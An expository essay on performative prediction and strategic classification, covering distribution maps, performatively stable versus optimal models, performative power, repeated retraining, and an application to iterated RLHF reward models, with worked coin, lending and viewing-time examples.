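# Performative Prediction and Strategic Classification: Formal Models of How People Respond to Learned Systems

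## Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is prediction in which deploying the model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. Traffic forecasts, for example, change traffic, and recommendations change what people watch and come to like. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named and formalized this recent branch of machine learning, which draws on older ideas from economics and sociology. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does something instead of describing something.

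A bank fits a model to its records of past loans to predict which applicants will default. When the model predicts a high risk of default, the bank charges the applicant a high interest rate. This makes the loan harder to repay, so the applicant becomes more likely to default than the model predicted.

Supervised learning, the standard method for building such a model, has no place for that last step. It starts from past cases. Each case z has features x (income, debts, payment history) and an outcome y (1 for a default, 0 for repayment). The model turns features into a prediction through a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, which go by the single letter θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores the error on one case. Under squared loss, a prediction of 0.10 costs 0.81 if the applicant defaults and 0.01 if the applicant repays. The risk of a model is its average loss over the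 distribution D that the cases come from:

Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

Training is a search for the θ with the lowest risk, and D stays the same throughout the search.

In an invented example, 10% of a group of applicants who look alike on paper defaulted at the old interest rate. The best single prediction for the group is 0.10, with a risk of 0.09. The bank deploys the model and raises their rate, and now 14% default. The same prediction has a risk of 0.122 on the new cases. The usual remedy is retraining, or fitting the model again on fresher data, which here gives a prediction of 0.14 and lowers the risk only slightly, to 0.1204. Nearly all of the added risk remains because the bank's pricing has made the borrowers harder to predict. If the bank sets its rates by the retrained model, the default rate will change again.

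### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution D with a function, the distribution map D(θ). For each model θ that someone might deploy, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results. The natural yardstick for a model then becomes Risk(θ, D(θ)), its performative risk, in which θ appears twice: once because the model makes the predictions and once because it helps to produce the cases. (A model can be the best fit to the data it induces without having the lowest performative risk of all models, a distinction that much of the theory turns on.)

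The simplest map in Perdomo and colleagues describes a biased coin. The feature x is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability of heads is

½ + μx + εθx.

The number μ is the real connection between feature and outcome, and ε is how strongly the prediction pushes the outcome in its own direction. Let μ be 0.2 and ε be 0.25. While the deployed model predicts ½ for every coin (θ = 0), coins with x = +1 land heads 70% of the time. A model fitted to those tosses has θ = 0.2 and predicts 0.70 for these coins. Once it is deployed, they land heads 75% of the time. A model refitted to the new tosses predicts 0.75, and deploying it raises the rate to 76.25%. With "default" in place of "heads", this is a simplified version of the bank example.

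One assumption behind the map is that the same model always induces the same data, whenever and however often someone deploys it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe this in terms of memory, with the environment reacting to each model as if it were the first. This rules out a recession that raises defaults whatever the bank does, as well as borrowers who are still reacting to last year's model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the founding paper, defend the restriction on the grounds that data drift for many reasons and the map isolates the drift that the model itself causes. This is a fair defence of a starting point, but the assumption is a strong one for people, who do remember earlier models.

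The other assumption is that the learner generally does not know the map. The bank can collect data only under the model it has deployed, which means sampling from D(θ) at a single θ, so it has no records of how people would respond to a different model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that if the bank knew the map well enough to simulate it, it could test as many rounds of deployment and response as it liked without affecting real customers.

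### Changes in features and changes in outcomes

The definition of D(θ) does not specify why the data change. Deployment can change them in two broad ways. It can change the features, meaning who or what the model makes predictions about, or it can change the outcomes that follow from given features. Statisticians call a change in the features alone covariate shift, and a change in the relation between features and outcomes concept shift.

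*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates both channels with hospital examples. In the feature channel, a system that predicts how urgently patients need care may alter when and how patients arrive. This changes the mix of patients, but a given set of symptoms still points to the same illness. In the outcome channel, a model predicts which discharged patients will soon be readmitted. Staff follow up on the high-risk patients and keep some of them out of hospital, so the same features now go with a lower readmission rate, and the prediction is self-defeating. A forecast of death can be self-fulfilling if doctors respond to it by withdrawing life-saving treatment.

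A model can change the distribution of features in later training data even if the people it scores don't react to it. A bank learns whether a loan is repaid only if it makes the loan, so its next training set contains only applicants whom the last model rated as safe enough.

Lending can involve both effects. The interest rate can affect whether a borrower defaults, so Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a model might predict default at a stated interest rate, with the rate as one of its inputs. They consider the other effect harder to fix. Applicants who know that a model is being used to assess them may change their payment patterns to look safer, and the correlations in the old records then no longer hold.

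Strategic classification is one way to specify the map D(θ), by assuming that people see or guess the rule and change their features, at a cost, to get a better outcome. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school might use it in admissions, and parents could then buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. The example also shows that the two channels are not always separable. The parents change only a feature, but once many of them do so, children from homes full of books do less well on average than before, so the relation between feature and outcome changes too.

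A prediction can change the outcome it predicts even when nobody is trying to game the system. When a navigation service predicts that a quiet road will be fast and sends a concert crowd down it, the road jams because every driver trusted the forecast.

### A century of the same problem

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he reasoned that any forecast with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. The sociologist Robert Merton named one form of this problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, a sound bank fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. By contrast, he noted, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. His main concern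 was racial prejudice. White unionists kept Black workers out of the unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, but exclusion had left many of them little other work. In a footnote, he described the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails to come true.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, argued against Morgenstern's claim that public forecasts of social events must fail. They held that a correct public forecast is possible in principle. Let ŷ be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, and let R(ŷ) be the share the candidate gets once voters have read it. The forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. Suppose a bandwagon effect makes R(ŷ) = 0.30 + 0.5ŷ. Publishing a forecast of 50% then produces a share of 55%, so that forecast is wrong, but publishing 60%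 produces 60%, so that forecast is correct.

Simon argued that such a number exists whenever R is continuous. In a square with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis, the diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. The curve of R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal's lower corner, and ends on the right edge, at or below its upper corner. Because the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication.

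The proof is correct, but it establishes only that the number exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) stresses in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find it, the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that in a market model with uncertainty, even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data. The critique *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* objects that the burden of Simon's proof is sociological and not really mathematical. The objection has some merit, because the mathematics is school calculus once a reader grants a fixed, continuous response function, and whether people respond that way is a sociological question.

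In the 1970s the problem reappeared as a warning about economic policy. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the parameters of an economic model reflect the decision rules of households and firms, who revise those rules when the government changes its own. A model can therefore track the economy well under one policy and be useless for comparing that policy with another. Lucas wrote the behavioural parameters as θ(λ), a function of the government's policy λ, which is close to a distribution map in different notation. Charles Goodhart gave the same warning in 1975. His law says that a pattern economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (original wording, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018).

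Machine learning researchers came to the problem through spam filtering. Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), modelled an email provider that commits to a filter and a spammer who writes new messages with the filter in mind. Hardt and colleagues applied the same order of moves, rule first and response second, to people facing decisions about schools, jobs and credit. Perdomo and colleagues then replaced the specific account of how people respond with a limit on how far the data move when the model changes. Their guarantee that repeated retraining converges also requires a loss function that is smooth and strongly convex, which means curved like a bowl with a single lowest point. In 1954, the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had studied the influence of one public forecast of one aggregate number, whereas in Perdomo and colleagues'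 framework a lending model can make a separate prediction for every applicant and influence the population through their combined effect.

### Reward models and policies

A language model can generate the data that people are asked to judge. Given a prompt, it assigns probabilities to possible answers and samples one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to shift those probabilities towards answers people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a system of three parts: collecting human preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimizing a policy against the reward model.

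The reward model is a model fitted to human judgments that scores outputs. People rarely give it scores to copy, because it is hard to say whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7 and much easier to say which of two answers is better. The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents as a widely used choice. If r(y) is the score of answer y and r(y′) the score of a rival answer to the same prompt, then

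P(a person prefers y to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning, where the features are a prompt with two answers and the outcome is the person's choice. Because the formula puts all answers on a single scale, it cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

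The policy is the deployed system whose outputs are chosen to score well under the reward model. Developers usually start from an existing language model and adjust it to raise its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms (2026)* describes the weight on that penalty as a dial, with a small weight allowing aggressive pursuit of the score and a large one keeping the policy near the original. The weight therefore also controls how much a reward model can change the answers people see next.

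This does not affect the reward model in a single round of RLHF, because people made their comparisons before the policy existed. It matters in iterated RLHF, where developers refit the reward model to new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs. Suppose the first raters slightly favoured long answers. The policy learns to write at length, so the second set of raters compares long answers with other long answers, which is an effect through the feature channel. There is also an effect through the outcome channel if people who have spent months reading such answers come to judge the same pair differently.

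The reward model is then in the same position as the bank's default model, except that it affects people only through the policy. It may predict their choices very accurately. This could be because it describes what they want, or because the policy has narrowed their choices or changed the people who choose. What does a model of human preferences learn when the system it trained has shaped its data?

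## Stable models and optimal models

A bank that keeps retraining its model for predicting loan defaults may eventually get the same model each time. No other model then fits the current borrowers better, but a different one might have done better overall because it would have led to different borrowers. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best fit for the borrowers it leads to, and optimal if no other model would do better once each is judged on its own borrowers.

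Both definitions need a way to score one model on the data that another model induces. Let θ be the deployed model and θ′ the model to score. The decoupled risk is

Risk(θ′, D(θ)) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ).

After the bank deploys θ and records what its borrowers do, it can estimate this number for any θ′ without deploying θ′. The performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), is the case where the model being evaluated is also the one deployed.

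A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ_PS induces:

Risk(θ_PS, D(θ_PS)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ_PS)) for every θ′.

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PO)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′.

The two conditions differ only in the data on the right-hand side. Both require the model's loss on the data it induces to be no higher than the loss of any alternative model. Stability measures the alternative's loss on that same data, while optimality measures it on the data the alternative would induce.

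Stability is much easier to check than optimality. A bank can collect data under its current model, fit a new model to them and see whether the new one does better on those data. If it doesn't, the current model is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that there is no such test for optimality, because data collected under one model generally provide no information about how another would perform once deployed. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

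Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon did not need to distinguish stable from optimal models in 1954. A public forecast that comes true has no error, so no other forecast can be more accurate. A model of individual borrowers usually has some error even when all its probabilities are right, and the amount can differ between models, so a stable model may not be optimal.

### The coin example in full

The biased coin example of Perdomo and colleagues can be solved by hand. As before, the model predicts that the probability of heads is ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, with x = ±1. This time μ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, so the true slope under a deployed model θ is s = 0.3 + 0.1θ.

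If a coin lands heads with probability p and the model predicts q, the expected squared loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The term p(1 − p) is noise, which remains even when the prediction is exactly right and is largest for a fair coin. The term (p − q)² is misfit. Putting in p = ½ + sx and q = ½ + θx, and using x² = 1, gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − s² + (s − θ)² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

A forecaster who ignores feedback fits the slope of the original coins, so θ = μ = 0.3. A stable model must equal the slope it induces, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.333. The optimal model minimizes PR(θ), so the derivative −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ is zero, which gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.375.

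| Model | θ | Predicted heads (x = +1) | Actual heads (x = +1) | Noise | Misfit | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.300 | 80.0% | 83.0% | 0.1411 | 0.0009 | 0.1420 |
| Stable | 0.333 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.1389 | 0 | 0.1389 |
| Optimal | 0.375 | 87.5% | 83.75% | 0.1361 | 0.0014 | 0.1375 |

The optimal model predicts a slope of 0.375, but the true slope in the data that results from deploying it is 0.3375. It still has the lowest risk because its exaggerated predictions push the coins further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict.

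The optimal model is also not stable. A forecaster who retrains on the optimal model's data gets θ = 0.3375, which has a loss of 0.1361 on those data, compared with 0.1375 for the optimal model. After the new model is deployed, the coins drift back towards 50–50, and its risk is 0.1386.

The exaggeration grows with ε, which the example requires to be below 0.2 to keep the true probability from exceeding 1. As ε approaches 0.2, the optimal model comes close to predicting heads with certainty for coins that land heads about 90% of the time. With ε = −0.1, each prediction weakens the pattern it describes, and the optimal model understates the slope, predicting a slope of 0.25 when the true slope is 0.275.

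The coin has exactly one stable model and one optimal model, but not every problem does. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. A θ below ½ produces data best fit by θ = 1, and any other θ produces data best fit by θ = 0, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No model is stable because the outcome jumps at ½, but θ = ½ is optimal, with a risk of ¼. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the distribution map has finite sensitivity, the loss is continuous and convex, and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set.

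A stable model may not be optimal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a self-fulfilling forecast. When the model predicts θx for a case with feature x, the outcome is random with mean θx and a spread that grows with the mean. Every θ correctly predicts the average it brings about, so every model is stable. But the risk grows with θ², so only θ = 0 is optimal, and checking for stability gives no information about performance in this case.

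### Learning and steering

A model can lower its performative risk in two ways. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split the candidate's risk like this:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning means lowering Risk(θ, D(φ)), the candidate's loss on present data. Steering means lowering the bracketed term, the change in loss that comes from moving the data. The equation is true simply because it adds and subtracts the same number, but it separates learning from steering, which a single accuracy score combines.

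Suppose the forecaster switches from the stable coin model to the optimal one. The loss on present data rises by 0.0017, from 0.1389 to 0.1406, because the optimal model describes the current coins less well. The coins then change in response to the new model, and the loss falls by 0.0031, to 0.1375.

This is more troubling if "heads" means "default". The switch raises the default rate among high-risk applicants from 83.3% to 83.75% and lowers it among low-risk applicants from 16.7% to 16.25%. The added defaults reduce the bank's squared error as much as the avoided ones do. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that in social settings the loss function has to weigh accuracy against such side effects. An "optimal" model is only the one with the lowest value of the loss the deployer chose. For the same reason, performative optimality is a poor target for a reward model, whose accuracy could rise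 because people's choices had become easier to predict.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform that predicts revenue. The platform can learn which videos people like. It can also reward creators for making very similar videos, whose popularity is easier to forecast, or recommend addictive videos.

How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. The same paper calls this performative power and defines it as

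P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], with the sum over all u in U.

U is the set of people (or other participants) and F the set of actions open to the firm, such as the models it could deploy. Person u's data are z(u) under present conditions and z_f(u) if the firm takes action f. The function dist measures the difference between the two, for instance in hours of viewing. P is the largest average change per person that any of these actions would cause.

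The definition describes a causal quantity that does not depend on the firm's intentions or on how anyone defines its market. An investigator can get a lower bound on this quantity by measuring the effect of any single action in F. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used a browser extension to measure it for online search.

Performative power limits the benefit of steering. Let θ_SL be a model fitted in the ordinary way to data from any earlier deployment, and let L_z be the most that the loss on one case can change per unit of change in its data. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner prove that

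PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4·L_z·P.

A firm with no performative power can therefore do no better than ordinary supervised learning. Such a firm is like a price-taker in economics, a seller too small to influence the market price. In one theoretical model, competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes is enough to bring performative power to zero. Real services are rarely perfect substitutes, so this result is best read as a limiting case.

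The inequality is also loose. Suppose each coin has a fixed threshold at which a prediction tips it from tails to heads. Starting from the stable model, a forecaster who can choose any θ from 0 to 0.5 can change at most 3.3% of the outcomes, so P is 0.033. Since L_z is 1, the inequality limits the gain from steering to 0.133. The actual gain is 0.0014, nearly a hundred times smaller. High performative power is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a large gain from steering.

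### How far apart the two models can be

If the stable and optimal models were always close together, the distinction would hardly matter in practice, and a bank could simply retrain. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2·L_z·ε/γ.

The left-hand side is the distance between the two models' parameters. L_z has the same meaning as before. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes:

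W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

where W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift the cases in one distribution to turn it into the other. For the coin this is the same ε as before: a change of 0.1 in θ changes 1% of the outcomes. The last symbol, γ, is the curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. On fixed data, a model at distance r from the best one has a loss at least γr²/2 higher.

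The bound follows from comparing the loss added by a worse fit with the loss removed by steering the data. Suppose the optimal model is at distance r from the stable one. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss exceeds the stable model's by at least γr²/2. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εr, which can lower its loss by at most L_z·ε·r. The optimal model cannot have a higher performative risk than the stable one, so L_z·ε·r ≥ γr²/2. Dividing both sides by γr/2 gives the bound.

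For the coin, γ is 2 and L_z is 1, so the two models can be at most 0.1 apart. This bound is useful because the scale runs only from 0 to 0.5. The actual distance is 0.042.

It stops being useful when L_z is large or γ is small, because the permitted distance can then exceed the whole range of models under consideration. Miller and colleagues built an example where this happens and the stable model is the worst one available. A version with numbers might concern a platform that forecasts θ hours of viewing, with θ between 0 and 10. Viewers respond to the forecast, through what the platform then promotes, by watching z = 0.75θ hours. The loss is

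ℓ(z; θ) = −θz + θ²/2 = ½(θ − z)² − ½z².

This loss is squared error minus a bonus for viewing time. It could describe a firm that wants accurate forecasts and also profits from a larger audience. On any fixed data the bonus is constant, so it doesn't affect retraining, and the best forecast is θ = z. A platform that starts at 10 retrains to 7.5, then 5.6, then 4.2, and approaches 0, the only stable forecast.

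The performative risk, however, is −0.25θ². It rises from −25 at a forecast of 10 to 0 at the stable point, so every round of retraining increases the risk and the process ends at the maximum. Widening the range of forecasts can make this gap arbitrarily large. The distance bound is uninformative here because L_z is 10, so the bound allows a distance of 15 when no two forecasts are more than 10 apart.

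Plain squared error can also produce a large gap between the stable and optimal forecasts, even without a bonus that retraining was never meant to improve. In another example from Miller and colleagues, outcomes have a fixed mean μ and a standard deviation of εθ, so larger forecasts make outcomes more variable. The stable forecast is μ for any ε, while the optimal forecast is μ/(1 + ε²). With μ = 10, ε = 1, and half the squared error as the loss, the stable forecast of 10 has a risk of 50, and the optimal forecast of 5 has a risk of 25. The optimal forecast is 5 below the mean outcome, but it halves the standard deviation from 10 to 5.

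### When the performative risk is convex

The optimal model is the one that minimizes PR(θ). It is much easier to find if PR is convex, or bowl-shaped, because a search that keeps going downhill then cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally lowest. In ordinary supervised learning, a convex loss makes the risk convex, but with feedback it may not. In the platform example, the loss is convex for any fixed viewing time, but the performative risk is concave, an upside-down bowl.

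Miller and colleagues identified two conditions that together restore convexity. One is mixture dominance. Take any two models θ and θ′ and a weight α between 0 and 1. For every model θ₀ used to score the data,

Risk(θ₀, D(αθ + (1 − α)θ′)) ≤ Risk(θ₀, αD(θ) + (1 − α)D(θ′)).

In the lending example, the bank could deploy a model whose parameters are a weighted average of two other models' parameters, or it could pool the borrowers that each of those two models would produce, in the same proportions. Under mixture dominance, any scoring model's loss on the averaged model's borrowers is no higher than its loss on the pool.

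The other condition is low sensitivity. Let β be the loss's smoothness, the most that its slope in θ can change per unit of change in the data. Given mixture dominance, the curvature of the performative risk is at least γ − 2εβ, so the risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), or equivalently if the influence ratio ρ = εβ/γ is at most ½. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, and the curvature of PR equals this lower bound, 2 − 0.4 = 1.6.

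Repeated retraining converges under a weaker condition, ρ < 1. When ρ is between ½ and 1, as in the platform example (ρ = 0.75), retraining converges, but not necessarily to a good model. Convergence in this range is easy to mistake for success, because the forecasts stop changing and fit the data perfectly.

The threshold of ½ is the best possible in general, but in some problems the performative risk is convex however strong the feedback. Miller and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that discourages voting and so shifts the margin by an amount linear in θ. The forecast error is then also linear in θ, so its square is convex. For instance, if outcomes average 2θ for any forecast θ, retraining from 1 gives 2, 4, 8 and so on without converging, but the performative risk is convex with its minimum at 0. Lee and Zrnic (2026) note in *Partially Performative Prediction* that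 convexity is also easier to achieve when part of the data comes from sources that the model cannot influence.

### Finding the optimal model

Even with a convex risk, the bank cannot find the optimal model from records of a single deployment. Suppose a forecaster deploys θ = 0.3 and sees coins with a true slope of 0.33. That slope fits μ = 0.33 with no feedback, where the optimal model is 0.33. It also fits μ = 0.3 with ε = 0.1, where the optimum is 0.375, and μ = 0.27 with ε = 0.2, where it is 0.45. More coins from the same deployment won't distinguish these cases. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a lack of coverage: when every prediction comes from one fixed model, the effect of the prediction is hard to separate from the effect of the features used to make it.

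Trial and error requires the least knowledge. The learner deploys slightly altered versions of the current model, sees which have lower performative risk and moves in that direction. This requires no model of how people respond, but it guarantees a good result only if the performative risk is convex, and it is slow. According to Miller and colleagues, getting within Δ of the lowest risk with d parameters takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples. Ignoring constants, that is 100 million samples for 100 parameters and Δ = 0.01.

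Their own two-stage method replaces most of this trial and error with a model of the response. It assumes that the data are a baseline sample plus a shift that is linear in the parameters, z = z₀ + μθ, where μ is now an unknown matrix. In the first stage, the learner deploys randomly chosen models and estimates μ by regressing the resulting data on the parameters. The learner then deploys θ = 0 to collect baseline cases. In the second stage, the learner simulates the data for any candidate model by adding the estimated shift to the baseline cases, and searches for the model with the lowest simulated risk without further deployments.

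The same idea solves the coin example in two deployments. With θ = 0, coins with x = +1 land heads 80% of the time, so μ is 0.3. With θ = 0.4, they land heads 84% of the time. The probability of heads rises by 0.04 when θ rises by 0.4, so ε is 0.1 and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.375. In general, the two-stage method needs on the order of d/Δ samples if the data have about as many dimensions as the model. With 100 parameters, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million.

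Miller and colleagues tested the method on a credit-scoring simulator in which applicants alter their features to look safer. When the response was weak, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while trial and error had not fully converged after a million. Both reached clearly higher accuracy than two versions of retraining. When the response was so strong that the theory no longer applied, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. Retraining stopped improving after about 10,000 samples, and trial and error never reached a useful level. However, the simulated applicants shift their features by exactly the kind of linear rule that the two-stage method assumes, so the experiment shows how much a correct model of the response helps, but not whether anyone has such a model in practice.

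With still more prior knowledge, a learner needs no exploratory deployments. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) considers the case where outcomes shift linearly with the predictions and the learner knows how they shift. The learner can then use a sample from before deployment to estimate any candidate model's performative risk without bias.

In practice the assumed response will be at least somewhat wrong. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) analyses what happens when the learner chooses a family of possible distribution maps anyway, fits it to data from several deployments, and optimizes as if the fitted map were the true one. The result has estimation error, which shrinks as the data accumulate, and error from misspecification, the gap between the true map and the best one in the family, which no amount of data removes.

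*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) states the guarantee in explicit form. If losses are at most a, the excess risk over the optimal model is at most

4a(η + κb),

where η is the misspecification, b is the error in the fitted parameters and κ is how quickly the assumed distributions change with those parameters. Lin and Zrnic show that if the model is right about everyone except a fraction p of people who behave unpredictably, η is at most p.

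The guarantee means that a small error in the model of people can cause only limited damage, but the limit can be loose. If losses are between 0 and 1 and 5% of people are unpredictable, the guarantee permits an excess risk of 0.2 even with unlimited data. In the coin example, predicting 50% for every coin has a lower excess risk, 0.1125. Actual performance may be far better than the worst case, but showing that requires evidence beyond the theorem.

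Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, avoid modelling the response altogether. They treat the task as a bandit problem, a sequence of choices where the chooser sees the result only of the option taken. Their method needs upper limits on ε and L_z but no convexity and no account of why people respond. It relies on the fact that a deployment reveals a whole distribution of data, on which the learner can score every other model. For any deployed θ and any untried θ′,

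Risk(θ′, D(θ)) − L_z·ε‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) + L_z·ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The margin is the most that the data could change if the learner switched to θ′, multiplied by the effect of that change on the loss.

The learner can use this inequality to rule out models without deploying them. Suppose the forecaster has deployed only the stable coin model, which has a risk of 0.1389. On the same coins, θ = 0 has a loss of 0.25. Subtracting the margin of 0.033 gives a performative risk of at least 0.217 for θ = 0. This is higher than the stable model's risk, so the forecaster has no reason to try θ = 0. Applying the same test to every θ from 0 to 0.5 leaves only those between 0.233 and 0.433, which include the optimum, 0.375. The forecaster then deploys models from the remaining range, narrows it again and repeats the process.

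Its weakness is the number of deployments. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the total excess risk over T deployments, the regret, and prove that it grows no faster than

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (L_z·ε)^(d/(d+2)),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is a measure of how many dimensions the search effectively has, at most the number of parameters. If ε is zero, only √T remains, the price of learning from finite samples. Otherwise the average excess risk per deployment falls roughly as T^(−1/(d+2)), so with d = 10, halving the guaranteed average takes about 4,000 times as many deployments.

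A website that can change its ranking every hour can feasibly run that many deployments, but a bank can't. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that people may take years to change their finances before they apply for another loan. If each deployment has to last long enough to see the full response, even a dozen could take so long that the bank no longer needs the answer.

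## Repeated retraining when the model's influence is weak

A bank can find a stable model by retraining repeatedly, without a theory of how its borrowers respond. It fits a model to data on how borrowers behaved under the previous model, deploys the new one, and repeats. This may take only three or four deployments, whereas searching for the optimal model can take thousands. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the model's effect on the data is weak enough, and their theorem gives the exact threshold.

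Let G(θ) be the model with the lowest loss on the data that θ induces:

G(θ) = the θ′ that minimizes Risk(θ′, D(θ)).

Repeated retraining applies G at each step, so θ_{t+1} = G(θ_t). A stable model is a fixed point of G, a model that G returns unchanged.

For the coin with μ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the best fit to the induced data is the true slope, so G(θ) = 0.3 + 0.1θ. A forecaster who starts by predicting 50% for every coin gets this sequence:

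| Round | Deployed θ | Best fit to the resulting data | Distance from the stable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3333 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.0333 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.333 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.3333 | 0.0003 |

Each round of retraining divides the distance to the stable model by ten. A forecaster who starts too high, at 0.5, gets 0.35, 0.335 and 0.3335 in the next three rounds and converges to the same model.

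### The convergence theorem

The theorem needs three assumptions. Two concern the loss, and ∇ℓ stands for its slope with respect to the parameters.

Strong convexity with constant γ means that the loss on every case curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola:

ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

Smoothness with constant β, as before, limits how much the slope can change with the data:

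‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

The third assumption is that the distribution map has a finite sensitivity ε, again measured in earth mover's distance (also known as Wasserstein distance).

Under these assumptions, any two deployed models θ and θ′ satisfy

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = εβ/γ.

If the influence ratio ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point:

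‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

Optimization researchers call this a linear rate, although the distance shrinks geometrically. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so ρ is 0.1, the factor in the table.

The rate matters when deployments are slow. Under the bound, cutting the distance by a factor of 1,000 takes 3 rounds at ρ = 0.1, 10 rounds at ρ = 0.5 and 66 rounds at ρ = 0.9. A bank that retrains every quarter would need more than 16 years to complete 66 rounds.

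The ratio ρ does not depend on the parameters' units. Doubling every parameter halves ε, but it also halves β and divides γ by four, so ρ stays the same. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that rescaling the problem therefore cannot make the condition hold.

### Why the models converge

The proof compares two forces. The curvature of the loss holds successive models together, while the shift in the data pushes them apart.

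Retraining on the data from a deployed model θ′ gives G(θ′), which lies at the bottom of the bowl-shaped average loss for those data, where the slope is zero. If the data come from another deployed model θ instead, the cases move by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β. The slope of the average loss for θ's data is therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖ at G(θ′).

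The new bowl has its bottom at G(θ), and its slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from there. A point with a slope of at most βε‖θ − θ′‖ must then lie within (βε/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ of the bottom, which is the claimed bound. (If the best model lies on the edge of the permitted range, its slope need not be zero, but a similar inequality does the same work.)

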